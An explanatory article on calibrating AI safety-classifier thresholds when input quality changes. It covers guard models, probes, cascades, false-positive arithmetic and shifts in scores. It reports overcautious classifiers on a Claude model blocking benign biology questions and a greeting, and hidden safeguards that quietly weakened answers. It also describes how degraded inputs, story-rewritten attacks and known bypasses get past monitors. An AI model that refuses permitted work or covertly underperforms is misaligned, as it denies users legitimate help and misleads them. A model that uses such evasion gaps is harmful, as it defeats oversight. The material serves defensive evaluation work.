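# Keeping AI safety classifier thresholds calibrated when input quality changes

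## Safety classifiers, thresholds and input quality

A safety classifier is a model that scores the inputs or outputs of an AI system for harm. Companies that offer chatbots run these classifiers alongside their main models to catch misuse such as requests for weapons instructions, attempts to talk a model out of its rules (jailbreaks), and commands hidden in web pages or files that an AI agent might read (prompt injection). If the score is above a set threshold, the system acts, for example by blocking the request. Otherwise, the conversation continues.

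The developer usually chooses the threshold by scoring a set of inputs with known labels, called the calibration set, and picking the value that gives tolerable error rates. The system then applies that threshold to every input it receives. Those inputs may contain more misspellings than the calibration set, come from a speech recogniser, or run to hundreds of pages, and the measured error rates may then no longer hold. Keeping a threshold calibrated means keeping error rates near their targets when the form of the inputs changes.

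### What a classifier takes in and returns

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to build a safety classifier. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and the classifier learns to separate the two groups without receiving the policy. Its input may be a prompt, a response or a whole conversation, and often includes text that no user typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's checks cover everything the main model reads, including files, memory and web search results.

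One common design is the guard model, a separate language model that developers have fine-tuned for classification. Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, distinguish prompt classification, where the guard model receives only the user's text, from response classification, where it receives the answer as well. Guard models typically reply in words such as "safe" or "unsafe", so getting a score takes an extra step. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a raw number, a logit, for each candidate. If *u* is the logit for "unsafe" and *s* the logit for "safe", then

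score = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*))

Logits of 3 and 1 give a score of 0.88. The guard model in Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) uses the same calculation with "yes" and "no". The operator writes a question, such as whether the content promotes physical violence, and the model answers it for a given text or image. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming guard model that labels the prompt and then each token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer as it appears, so the system can stop an answer partway.

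A probe is a much smaller classifier, either a logistic regression or a small neural network. Its input is the main model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own. The simplest kind of probe multiplies the activations at each token by a set of learned weights, averages the results over all tokens, and converts the average to a score between 0 and 1.

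The remaining design is a prompted language model, in which a general-purpose model receives the content with instructions for judging it and returns a verdict. Kramár and colleagues use that verdict directly, without a threshold. An operator who wants an adjustable threshold can instead use the probability of the verdict's token, as with a guard model. Hu (2026) does this for general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark of content moderators. The designs can overlap. For example, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-safeguard for safety classification, but developers supply the policy with each request, so they can change it without retraining the model.

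Because the designs need such different amounts of compute, developers chain them. In the cascade Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe has two thresholds. It passes inputs that score at or below the lower threshold, flags those at or above the upper one, and sends anything in between to a prompted language model. Passing an uncertain input to a stronger classifier or to a person is called deferral.

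Systems also respond to flags in different ways. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract its models' internal reasoning, but for some cybersecurity requests its system switches to a less capable model, which then answers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes sending flagged accounts and conversations to trained reviewers, who can dismiss the flag, escalate it or ban the user. A system that monitors an agent can also pause the task and ask the user to check the next action, as in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The response to a flag matters for the threshold because a false alarm that triggers a second check is easier to tolerate than one that ends somebody's work. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain that the first stage of their cascade can tolerate more false positives because a flag there leads to escalation rather than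 refusal.

### Error rates

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 harmful and 10,000 benign inputs, with the threshold at 0.7.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share it misses, here 10%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs it flags, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. A threshold's operating point is the pair of error rates it produces on a given population of inputs. Raising the threshold can only move inputs from flagged to unflagged, so the FPR falls or stays the same while the FNR rises or stays the same. Lowering both rates at once requires a better classifier.

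Counts at one threshold give little information about other thresholds. To summarize performance across all thresholds, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random benign one. For example, if three harmful inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Halving every score leaves the AUROC unchanged because the order stays the same, but a threshold of 0.55, which used to catch two of the three harmful inputs, now catches none. A high AUROC is therefore not evidence that a particular threshold still works.

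The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely a classifier's scores match the actual rates of harmful inputs. Inputs are sorted into bins by score, and the ECE is the average gap between each bin's mean score and the share of its inputs that are harmful, weighted by bin size. The table's two columns can serve as bins, though real calculations use more. Of the 1,000 flagged inputs, 90% are harmful, so an average score of 0.95 would give a gap of 0.05. Of the other 10,000, 1% are harmful, so an average score of 0.03 would give a gap of 0.02. The ECE would then be about 0.023. Liu and colleagues use a variant that compares the model's confidence in its chosen label with how often that label is right, so a score of 0.03 counts as 97% confidence in "safe". This variant can give a different figure for the same classifier because it puts confident "safe" and confident "unsafe" verdicts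 in the same bin.

### Why rare harm produces mostly false alarms

In the table, 900 of the 1,000 flags are correct, so the precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 90%. Precision would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, because serious harm is likely to be far rarer there than in the test, where one input in eleven was harmful.

Say one request in 10,000 is harmful. A million requests then contain 100 harmful ones, of which the classifier flags 90. They also contain 999,900 benign ones, and 1% of those is 9,999. So the system raises 10,089 flags, of which 90 are right: a precision of 0.9%, or about 111 false alarms for every true one. The classifier and its threshold are the same as before. The general formula, which Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, apply to detectors of compromised AI agents, is

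precision = π*D* / (π*D* + (1 − π)*F*)

where π is the prevalence (the share of inputs that are harmful), *D* the detection rate and *F* the FPR. A better detection rate hardly helps. Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful requests, precision would only reach about 1%. For half of the flags to be correct at 90% detection, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one benign request in 11,000.

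Forgetting this is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, traces the fallacy to 1973 work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The AUROC does not reveal this mistake because, as Abbasi and colleagues note, the curve behind it does not depend on prevalence.

An operator who needs a very low FPR has to set the threshold far out in the tail of the benign scores, where there is little calibration data. With 10,000 benign examples, an FPR of 0.01% corresponds to a single false positive. At that FPR, a change in the form of the input that pushes even a few benign scores per thousand over the threshold would multiply the number of false positives.

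### Two meanings of "calibrated"

The word "calibrated" causes confusion because it has two meanings in this field. Mistral advertises a "calibrated safety score" in the sense of probability calibration, which means that 80% of the inputs that score 0.8 should be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues write that they calibrated their thresholds to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This is threshold calibration, which means choosing a threshold so that an error rate, usually the FPR, meets a stated target.

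A classifier's threshold can give the intended false positive rate (FPR) even if its scores are not calibrated probabilities. For example, setting the threshold between the 100th and 101st highest scores of 10,000 benign inputs gives an FPR of exactly 1% on that set, unless those two scores are tied. This is true whether the scores near the threshold are around 0.99 or around 0.2.

A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated and still miss its false positive rate (FPR) target. Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 inputs at 0.8, of which 800 are harmful, and 9,000 inputs at 0.02, of which 180 are harmful. Each score equals the share of harmful inputs that received it, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Yet a threshold of 0.5 flags 200 of the 9,020 benign inputs, an FPR of 2.2%, which fails a 1% target. A classifier that gave every input the same score, equal to the overall share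 of harmful inputs, would also have an ECE of zero, but it would be useless because no threshold could separate harmful inputs from benign ones.

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident probabilities, can change which inputs a system flags. It divides the difference between the two logits by one fitted number. With a divisor of 2, a difference of 4 becomes 2, and a score of 0.98 becomes 0.88. Hu points out that this improves the probabilities without changing the predicted labels or the order of the inputs. The labels stay the same if they switch at 0.5, because scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. But a system with a threshold of 0.95 would stop flagging the input in this example. To keep the same decisions, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.81 at the same time.

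### What input quality means

Input quality is how well an input's form supports a correct classification, regardless of whether its content is harmful. For example, the same benign question can be written in forms that differ in quality.

| Form | What reaches the classifier |
|---|---|
| Typed cleanly | Which cleaning products should I never mix? |
| Typed with errors | whcih claening prodcts shoud i nevr mix |
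| Through speech recognition | which cleaning products should i ever mix |
| Scanned image, after text recognition | Wh1ch cleaning producls should l never rnix? |
| Inside a long document | The clean sentence, on page 212 of a 300-page building manual |

In every row a person asked for safety advice, so the correct label is always "benign". The rows differ in how easily the classifier can reach that label from the input. The typing errors break familiar words into unfamiliar pieces. The speech recognition error is worse, because losing one consonant turned a question about avoiding danger into one that could be about causing it, and nothing in the transcript looks wrong. The manual has no errors, but a probe that averages over every token gives one sentence in 300 pages very little weight. Harmful requests can also arrive in any of these forms, in which case the risk is a miss instead of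 a false alarm.

The examples also show that quality in this sense depends on the classifier, not on how tidy the input is. A well-written paragraph in Welsh is a poor input for a classifier trained on English, and a faint scan may be no problem for one that takes images directly. A quality measure is a number that an operator computes from the input to predict how reliable the classifier's decision on it will be. An operator can also sort inputs into contexts, which are groups that the system can identify before it makes the decision, such as inputs in one language, in a length range or in a band of the quality measure.

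### Changes in quality, prevalence and policy

A safety classifier can suddenly raise more flags because of a change in input quality, in the share of harmful inputs, or in the harm policy, and each cause calls for a different response. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) distinguishes the corresponding changes in medical imaging: acquisition shift, where a different scanner or protocol produces a different image of the same anatomy; prevalence shift, where the share of sick patients changes; and annotation shift, where doctors label the same image differently.

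A change in input quality may change a classifier's scores even though the correct labels stay the same. The old threshold can then produce a different false positive rate and detection rate, so the operator has to measure both again on inputs of the new quality.

By contrast, a pure change in prevalence, as Abbasi and colleagues note, leaves the distribution of scores within each class unchanged. The FPR and the detection rate therefore stay the same, and a threshold set to a target FPR remains correct. Precision does change, as in the example of the million requests, and so does probability calibration. Suppose that in a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign inputs, a score of 0.8 correctly indicates an 80% chance that the input is harmful, or four harmful inputs for each benign one. Where one request in 10,000 is harmful, the same score corresponds to four harmful inputs for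 every 9,999 benign ones, or a 0.04% chance.

A policy change can alter the correct labels even when the inputs stay the same. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company later rewrote the rules that tell the classifier what is in scope, added detailed exemptions for benign uses, and retrained it. The same question about a lab result could trigger the classifier before the update and pass afterwards. Recalibrating on the old labels would not help, so the calibration set needs new ones. Upgrading the classifier can also shift scores when the inputs and policy are fixed, and OpenAI warns developers that rules built on its moderation scores may need recalibration for that reason.

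In practice, several of these changes happen together. A company that adds a voice interface to its chatbot gets transcripts with recognition errors, but it probably also gets different users with different questions, and the share of harmful requests may change. Comparing last month's flag rate with this month's will not separate these causes. A paired test isolates the effect of input form by scoring the same requests twice, once as typed text and once as transcripts of the same words read aloud, with the policy and classifier unchanged. Any difference in error rates then comes from the form of the input.

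## How AI companies choose thresholds

AI companies have published two main ways of choosing a threshold. In the first, they fix the false positive rate and accept whatever detection rate results. In the second, they weight each kind of error and pick the threshold with the lowest weighted total.

### Fixing the false positive rate

The more common recipe starts from a target FPR, written α, and has four steps:

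1. Collect benign inputs that resemble the expected traffic.
2. Score them with the classifier.
3. Set the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores, which is the value that a share α of them exceed.
4. Score a set of harmful inputs and measure the detection rate.

With 20,000 benign inputs and a target FPR of 0.1%, 20 inputs may exceed the threshold, so the threshold is the 21st-highest score. The FPR on new inputs will differ somewhat even if they come from the same source, because the threshold depends on a few extreme scores. In this example, there is a 95% chance that the true rate is between about 0.065% and 0.155%. Four times as many inputs would roughly halve the width of that range. But the range accounts only for random sampling error, and a change in input quality can push the rate well outside it.

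The recipe needs no harmful inputs until the last step, which makes it practical because real attacks are much scarcer than ordinary conversations. It also makes classifiers easier to compare, because an operator can set them all to the same false positive rate and see which one catches the most harmful inputs.

Cunningham and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. They then paid people to attack the resulting systems with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed enough answers to more than five of the eight. They also reported how often each system refused requests in production.

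| System | Refusals in production | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Final system, with a probe as first stage | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The systems in the top two rows had the same 0.1% target on WildChat, yet one refused almost twice the share of production requests that the other did. Both rates were below the target, which was good for users, but the recipe doesn't guarantee this. Systems with the same rate on WildChat can also differ on particular topics. When Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two fine-tuned classifiers to 0.1% on WildChat, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

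When harmful requests are rare, a system's refusal rate gives an approximate upper limit on its FPR, because refusals include harmful requests as well as false positives. For example, a system that refuses 0.05% of all requests cannot have an FPR much above 0.05%. An earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of production traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its use.

The developers of the two-stage cascade set the first stage's threshold so that the stage flagged the vast majority of examples from internal attack datasets, and they accepted the resulting false positives. The first stage passed about 10% of traffic to the second. The second stage sees only that traffic, so it can clear false alarms but cannot catch attacks that the first stage missed.

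Anthropic also uses a looser target for a different kind of monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude, Anthropic's main model, assesses each conversation right after responding and gives it a priority score for human review. At a 1% FPR, the assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so harmful conversations that it missed do not lower them. A 1% FPR would be high for a system that refuses requests, but here a false positive does not block the answer, because the user already has it.

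### Weighting the errors

Google DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse of its Gemini models follow the weighted approach. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimises

loss = Σ *w*ᵢ*E*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

where *E*ᵢ is the error rate on dataset *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The weight is 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on "hard negatives", which are benign security questions that resemble attacks. One example is a request to explain how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach.

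Under these weights, one percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten points of missed attacks or 25 points of false positives on hard negatives. Lowering the threshold is therefore worthwhile only while it catches more than ten extra points of attacks for each extra point of false positives on ordinary traffic. An invented example with three candidate thresholds shows the effect. Its cost columns are not divided by the total weight, which does not change the ranking.

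| Threshold | FPR on ordinary traffic | FNR | Cost with a miss weight of 5 | Cost with a miss weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.2% | 15% | 10 + 75 = 85 | 10 + 15 = 25 |
| Middle | 0.5% | 10% | 25 + 50 = 75 | 25 + 10 = 35 |
| Low | 1.5% | 6% | 75 + 30 = 105 | 75 + 6 = 81 |

With a miss weight of 5, the middle threshold wins. With a miss weight of 1, the high one does.

The weights may seem to treat a false alarm as worse than a missed attack, but they apply to rates, and benign requests vastly outnumber attacks. Let *M* be the harm from one missed attack, *A* the harm from one false alarm, and π the prevalence. The expected cost per request is

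π*M* × FNR + (1 − π)*A* × FPR

For the FPR to count ten times as much as the FNR, *M*/*A* must equal (1 − π)/(10π). If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the weights imply that a missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If one request in 100 is an attack, the ratio is only about 10. An operator who copies the weights to a product with a different prevalence is therefore making a different judgement about how bad a missed attack is relative to a false alarm.

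The weight of 2 did not affect the threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on a validation set that contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. They used the hard negatives later, to compare classifiers on test data. The probe they selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, 6.7% of short benign security questions and 11.5% of longer benign security conversations. The team considers occasional flags on such questions acceptable, but for someone who works in security, the relevant FPR is around ten times the rate for ordinary traffic, or more.

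Kramár and colleagues raised the weight on misses from 1 to 5 because the miss rate was extremely high. At a weight of 1, the same probe design flagged only 0.2% of ordinary prompts, but it missed 16.7% of short attacks, compared with 8.6% at a weight of 5. On attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories, the miss rate was 69.6% at a weight of 1 and 42.5% at a weight of 5. The team also tried hard limits on the false positive rate, but found the sudden jumps in that metric confusing. The revision suggests that choosing weights is not enough to set a threshold, since the team still had to judge whether the resulting error rates were tolerable.

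The two approaches also require different data when inputs change. If a chatbot starts to accept speech, the operator can restore a target FPR using only benign transcripts, which ordinary use will supply. Finding the new minimum of a weighted loss also requires transcripts of attacks, which the operator may have to record for this purpose.

### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic deliberately accepted many false positives when it launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The company said it had tuned the safeguards cautiously to release the model both safely and quickly. Requests flagged by the classifiers, including most requests about biology and chemistry, went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. On average, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

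That figure is not comparable with the 0.05% of requests in Cunningham and colleagues' final system, because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests, each equally and independently likely to trigger a classifier, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. The session figure also counts correct flags as well as false alarms.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained the policy as a "safety margin". The company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. This should catch more harmful requests, and a minor jailbreak may only unlock requests in the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

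In a follow-up on its cybersecurity rules, Anthropic listed what the margin covers. The classifiers block a large fraction of "low-risk dual use" requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or finding software flaws that other tools can already find. They are not meant to block debugging or secure coding, but sometimes do. Anthropic wrote that it can adjust the size of the margin, but its diagram of the margin has no numerical scale.

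Users began complaining almost immediately. On June 10, Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (The Register) that Mike Famulare, a disease-modelling researcher, had triggered the switch to Opus 4.8 in a session whose only user input was "hello!". Famulare said this happened on the first turn of nearly every session on the account, with no files in the conversation. A wide margin around biology does not obviously explain why a greeting was blocked, and Claburn gives no cause. An immunologist complained that the classifier flagged the word "cancer". Anthropic did not immediately provide a refusal rate, but a spokesperson acknowledged that the safeguards were too stringent.

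In an anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the tester sent the model 120 questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Subject | Blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
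| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The overall block rate of 36% is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the tester chose the mix of subjects. The samples are also small, so even a subject with no blocks could have a true block rate as high as 18%, and the gap between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance. But one blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, which suggests the classifier was reacting to the topic of biology rather than to danger.

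The response to a flag can affect how wide a margin the company needs. At launch, Fable 5 also had hidden safeguards against work on developing frontier language models, which made its answers less effective without the user's knowledge. After an outcry, Anthropic made them visible. It explained that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, whereas hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Anthropic called hiding the safeguards the wrong tradeoff.

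On June 12 Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 because of US export controls. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past the safeguards and have the model identify software vulnerabilities. Before restoring access on July 1, the company trained a new cyber classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the new classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say by how much.

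On August 7, Anthropic announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in its testing. The reduction came from the rewritten rules and retraining described earlier. Anthropic asked experts to comment on the new rules before using them to produce training data. Raising the threshold alone could also have cut fallbacks, but it would have let through every request that scored between the old and new thresholds, including any harmful ones.

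The company also checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, though the announcement gives no before-and-after detection rates. The 85% drop covers all biology fallbacks, and some of it may come from changes in what the rules restrict, so it does not measure the fall in the FPR.

False positives continued in cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a gap between their scores shows how much the safeguards lower performance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points to a gap of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards triggering on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The safeguards probably flagged more than 5.1% of tasks, because the weaker model that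 takes over flagged tasks can still complete some of them.

The error rates now also affect customers' bills. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company charges for some requests it blocks before any output, but only in biology, distillation (copying a model's abilities by training on its answers) and frontier model development. It says its false positive rates were lowest in these categories as of September 2026. Anthropic doesn't charge for blocks at the same stage in other categories, and it tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity.

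### Social media platforms

Social media companies use thresholds in a similar way, and have sometimes varied them by region. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that Meta normally hid a comment when its system rated the comment 80% likely to be hostile. After the Hamas attack on Israel that month, Meta lowered the threshold to 40% for much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories. If those scores were accurate probabilities, three out of four comments that scored exactly 25% would not be hostile. The true share could be quite different if the system was less accurate in Palestinian Arabic than in the language used to calibrate it.

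The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break these figures down by official EU language. Arabic is not an official EU language, so the law would not require a separate figure for the comments in the Meta example.

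Input quality also covers more than language. Kramár and colleagues report separate error rates for long inputs, conversations with several turns and different kinds of attack, but not for misspelt text, transcripts or scans. Cunningham and colleagues give one production refusal rate per system, which can hide a serious problem in a small group. If transcripts make up 1% of a system's traffic and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of them, they add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate. A system with an overall rate of 0.05% could therefore be wrongly flagging spoken requests more than 60 times as often as typed ones.

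## How lower input quality breaks a fixed threshold

A system's overall FPR is a weighted average of the FPRs in different groups of inputs. Suppose an operator sorts inputs into quality bands, such as clean text, misspelt text and speech transcripts. At a common threshold *t*,

*F*(*t*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*F*ᵢ(*t*)

where *w*ᵢ is band *i*'s share of the benign inputs and *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the share of benign inputs in that band that score above *t*. When harm is rare, a band's share of benign inputs is practically its share of all traffic. The overall detection rate follows the same formula, but the weights are each band's share of the harmful inputs. Those shares can look quite different, because attackers choose how to write their requests.

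The overall FPR can therefore rise because the mix changes, so that more traffic falls in a band with a high FPR, or because the scores within a band change. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a change in the mix. Developers build an algorithm on images from many kinds of site, but most of the hospitals that use it produce lower-quality images. Average performance drops even if the algorithm does as well as before on each kind of image. If a chatbot company replaces its speech recogniser, the scores within the transcript band may change even though the share of transcripts stays the same.

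If *w*′ and *F*′ are the new values, the total change splits exactly into these two parts:

*F*′(*t*) − *F*(*t*) = Σ (*w*′ᵢ − *w*ᵢ)*F*ᵢ(*t*) + Σ *w*′ᵢ(*F*′ᵢ(*t*) − *F*ᵢ(*t*))

The first sum is the effect of the mix and the second is the effect of the scores.

The rule that a change in prevalence leaves the FPR unchanged depends on the mix of input quality within the benign class staying the same. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned that the ROC curve can mispredict performance if a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates. Quality bands are such subclasses. If a new voice feature doubles the share of transcripts among benign requests, the FPR can change even if prevalence stays the same. Fawcett, in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that the problem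 mainly affects one of two general types of domain.

### A worked example

A hypothetical classifier produces a raw score that can be any number, like the difference between two logits. On clean inputs, benign scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and harmful scores follow N(3,1). Degraded inputs contain less information that separates the two classes, so their scores move closer together, with benign scores following N(0.8,1) and harmful scores following N(2.2,1).

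The operator calibrates on clean inputs for a 1% false positive rate. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold is 2.33. This is 0.67 below the mean of the clean harmful scores, so the classifier detects 75% of clean harmful inputs.

For degraded inputs, the same threshold is only 1.53 above the benign mean and is 0.13 above the harmful mean.

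| Error rates at a threshold of 2.33 | Clean inputs | Degraded inputs |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 1% | 6.3% |
| Detection rate | 75% | 45% |

Both rates have got worse at once, which moving a threshold on clean inputs could never do.

If 10% of benign traffic is degraded, the overall false positive rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6.3%, or about 1.5%. If 40% is degraded, the rate is 3.1%. A 1.5% rate might not cause concern, but the degraded 10% of traffic already produces 41% of the false positives. If harmful inputs are degraded in the same proportions, the overall detection rate is 72% in the first case and 63% in the second. If every attacker uses degraded inputs, the detection rate is 45% in both cases.

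An overall FPR of 3.1% could also come from a higher FPR within the degraded band. If the degraded share stayed at 10% but the FPR on degraded inputs rose to 22%, the total would be the same. To tell the two causes apart, the operator has to measure the FPR in each band.

### Moved scale and lost separation

In the example, a separate threshold for degraded inputs can restore either of the original rates but not both.

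| Threshold for degraded inputs | FPR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33, unchanged | 6.3% | 45% |
| 3.13, to restore the FPR | 1% | 18% |
| 1.53, to restore detection | 23% | 75% |

The distance between the class means has fallen from 3 standard deviations to 1.4. The AUROC has fallen from 0.98 to 0.84, and moving the threshold cannot raise it.

Suppose instead that degradation had added 0.8 to every score, so that benign scores followed N(0.8,1) and harmful scores N(3.8,1). The old threshold would still give an FPR of 6.3%, but a threshold of 3.13 would restore both the 1% FPR and the 75% detection rate, because the distance between the two distributions would be unchanged. If degradation had reduced that distance, changing the threshold could not restore both rates.

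Lost separation between benign and harmful scores limits how low the FPR can go at a given detection rate. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper on detectors of AI-written text, proves that a detector's FPR for a group of students is at least its detection rate minus the total variation distance between the group's writing and AI output. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Being flagged is one such event, so the detection rate and the FPR cannot differ by more than the distance. The same argument applies to the scores in the example. The distance between the degraded benign and harmful scores is 0.52, so 75% detection requires an FPR of at least 23%. The threshold of 1.53 already matches that limit to within rounding. A lower FPR at the same detection rate would require a different classifier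 or a better copy of the input.

In breast cancer screening, a change of scanner can shift a classifier's scores relative to a fixed threshold. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, set a cancer detector's threshold on images from one manufacturer's scanner, then tested it on images from three others. The AUROC held up, but the balance between missed cancers and false alarms changed substantially. On one scanner, the detection rate minus the FPR was only 0.30. The team then mapped that scanner's scores onto the original scanner's score distribution, without using diagnoses, and the difference rose to 0.65. The mapping keeps the images in the same order, so it affects decisions in the same way as a new threshold. Roschewitz and colleagues caution that it cannot recover lost AUROC and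 that it assumes roughly the same share of cancers in both sets of images.

Both problems can occur together. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call them "threshold shift" and "ranking collapse" in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. They trained probes on one benchmark of requests that combine an image with text, set thresholds for a 5% FPR, and applied the probes to another benchmark. In one direction of transfer, the probes flagged 55% to 80% of benign requests. Resetting the thresholds necessarily brought the FPR back to about 5%, because the team set and tested them on the same benign requests.

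Across both directions, however, the probes with reset thresholds caught on average only 6% to 14% of harmful requests. Thresholds chosen with knowledge of the test labels did hardly any better, while probes trained on the new benchmark caught 34% to 89%. An operator who checked only the false positive rate would have thought that resetting the thresholds had worked. The two benchmarks differ in content as well as form, so these figures do not isolate the effect of poor input quality.

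### How different score changes look

The table below shows how several kinds of input degradation affect the same invented classifier. The last column gives the detection rate after the operator resets the threshold for a 1% FPR on the degraded inputs.

| Change in scores | AUROC | FPR at 2.33 | FNR at 2.33 | Detection after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1% | 25% | 75% |
| All rise by 0.8 | 0.98 | 6.3% | 7% | 75% |
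| All fall by 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.09% | 55% | 75% |
| All shrink towards 1.5, including the spread | 0.98 | 0.05% | 61% | 75% |
| Class means move closer, spread unchanged | 0.84 | 6.3% | 55% | 18% |
| 40% of harmful scores collapse to the benign level | 0.79 | 1% | 55% | 45% |

When lower input quality shifts the scores of benign and harmful inputs in the same direction, the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) move in opposite directions. Operators are likely to notice an upward shift because users complain about false alarms. A downward shift is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. The classifier blocks fewer users, but it misses more than twice as many harmful inputs as before.

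Whether a new threshold can correct for compression depends on the spread of scores within each class. In both of the table's compression rows, the class means move from 0 and 3 to 0.8 and 2.2. If the spread shrinks in proportion, the inputs keep their ranking, and a threshold of 1.89 restores the original performance. If the spread stays the same, the classes overlap more, and no threshold can fully recover the lost performance. An operator can't distinguish these cases from average scores alone, and also needs the spread within each class or, better, the AUROC on labelled examples.

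In the collapse row, 40% of degraded harmful inputs score as if they were clean and benign. This could happen if a speech recogniser drops the one word that made a request dangerous. Benign scores do not change, so the FPR does not change either. A monitor that tracks only false alarms would therefore miss the problem. To get back to 75% detection, the operator would have to accept an FPR of 38%.

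Deferral does not catch these inputs either. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) uses the term "confident miss" for a harmful response that a safety judge passes as safe so confidently that the system does not consult a second judge. In a cascade with two thresholds, the equivalent is a harmful input that scores below the lower threshold. A classifier can make such mistakes even if it ranks inputs well on average. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe content well on held-out benchmarks but made comparatively many errors with over 90% confidence.

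The AUROC can also fall so far that resetting the threshold is pointless. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), probes retrained on several languages had AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.56 (random guessing gives 0.5) on prompts that switched between languages.

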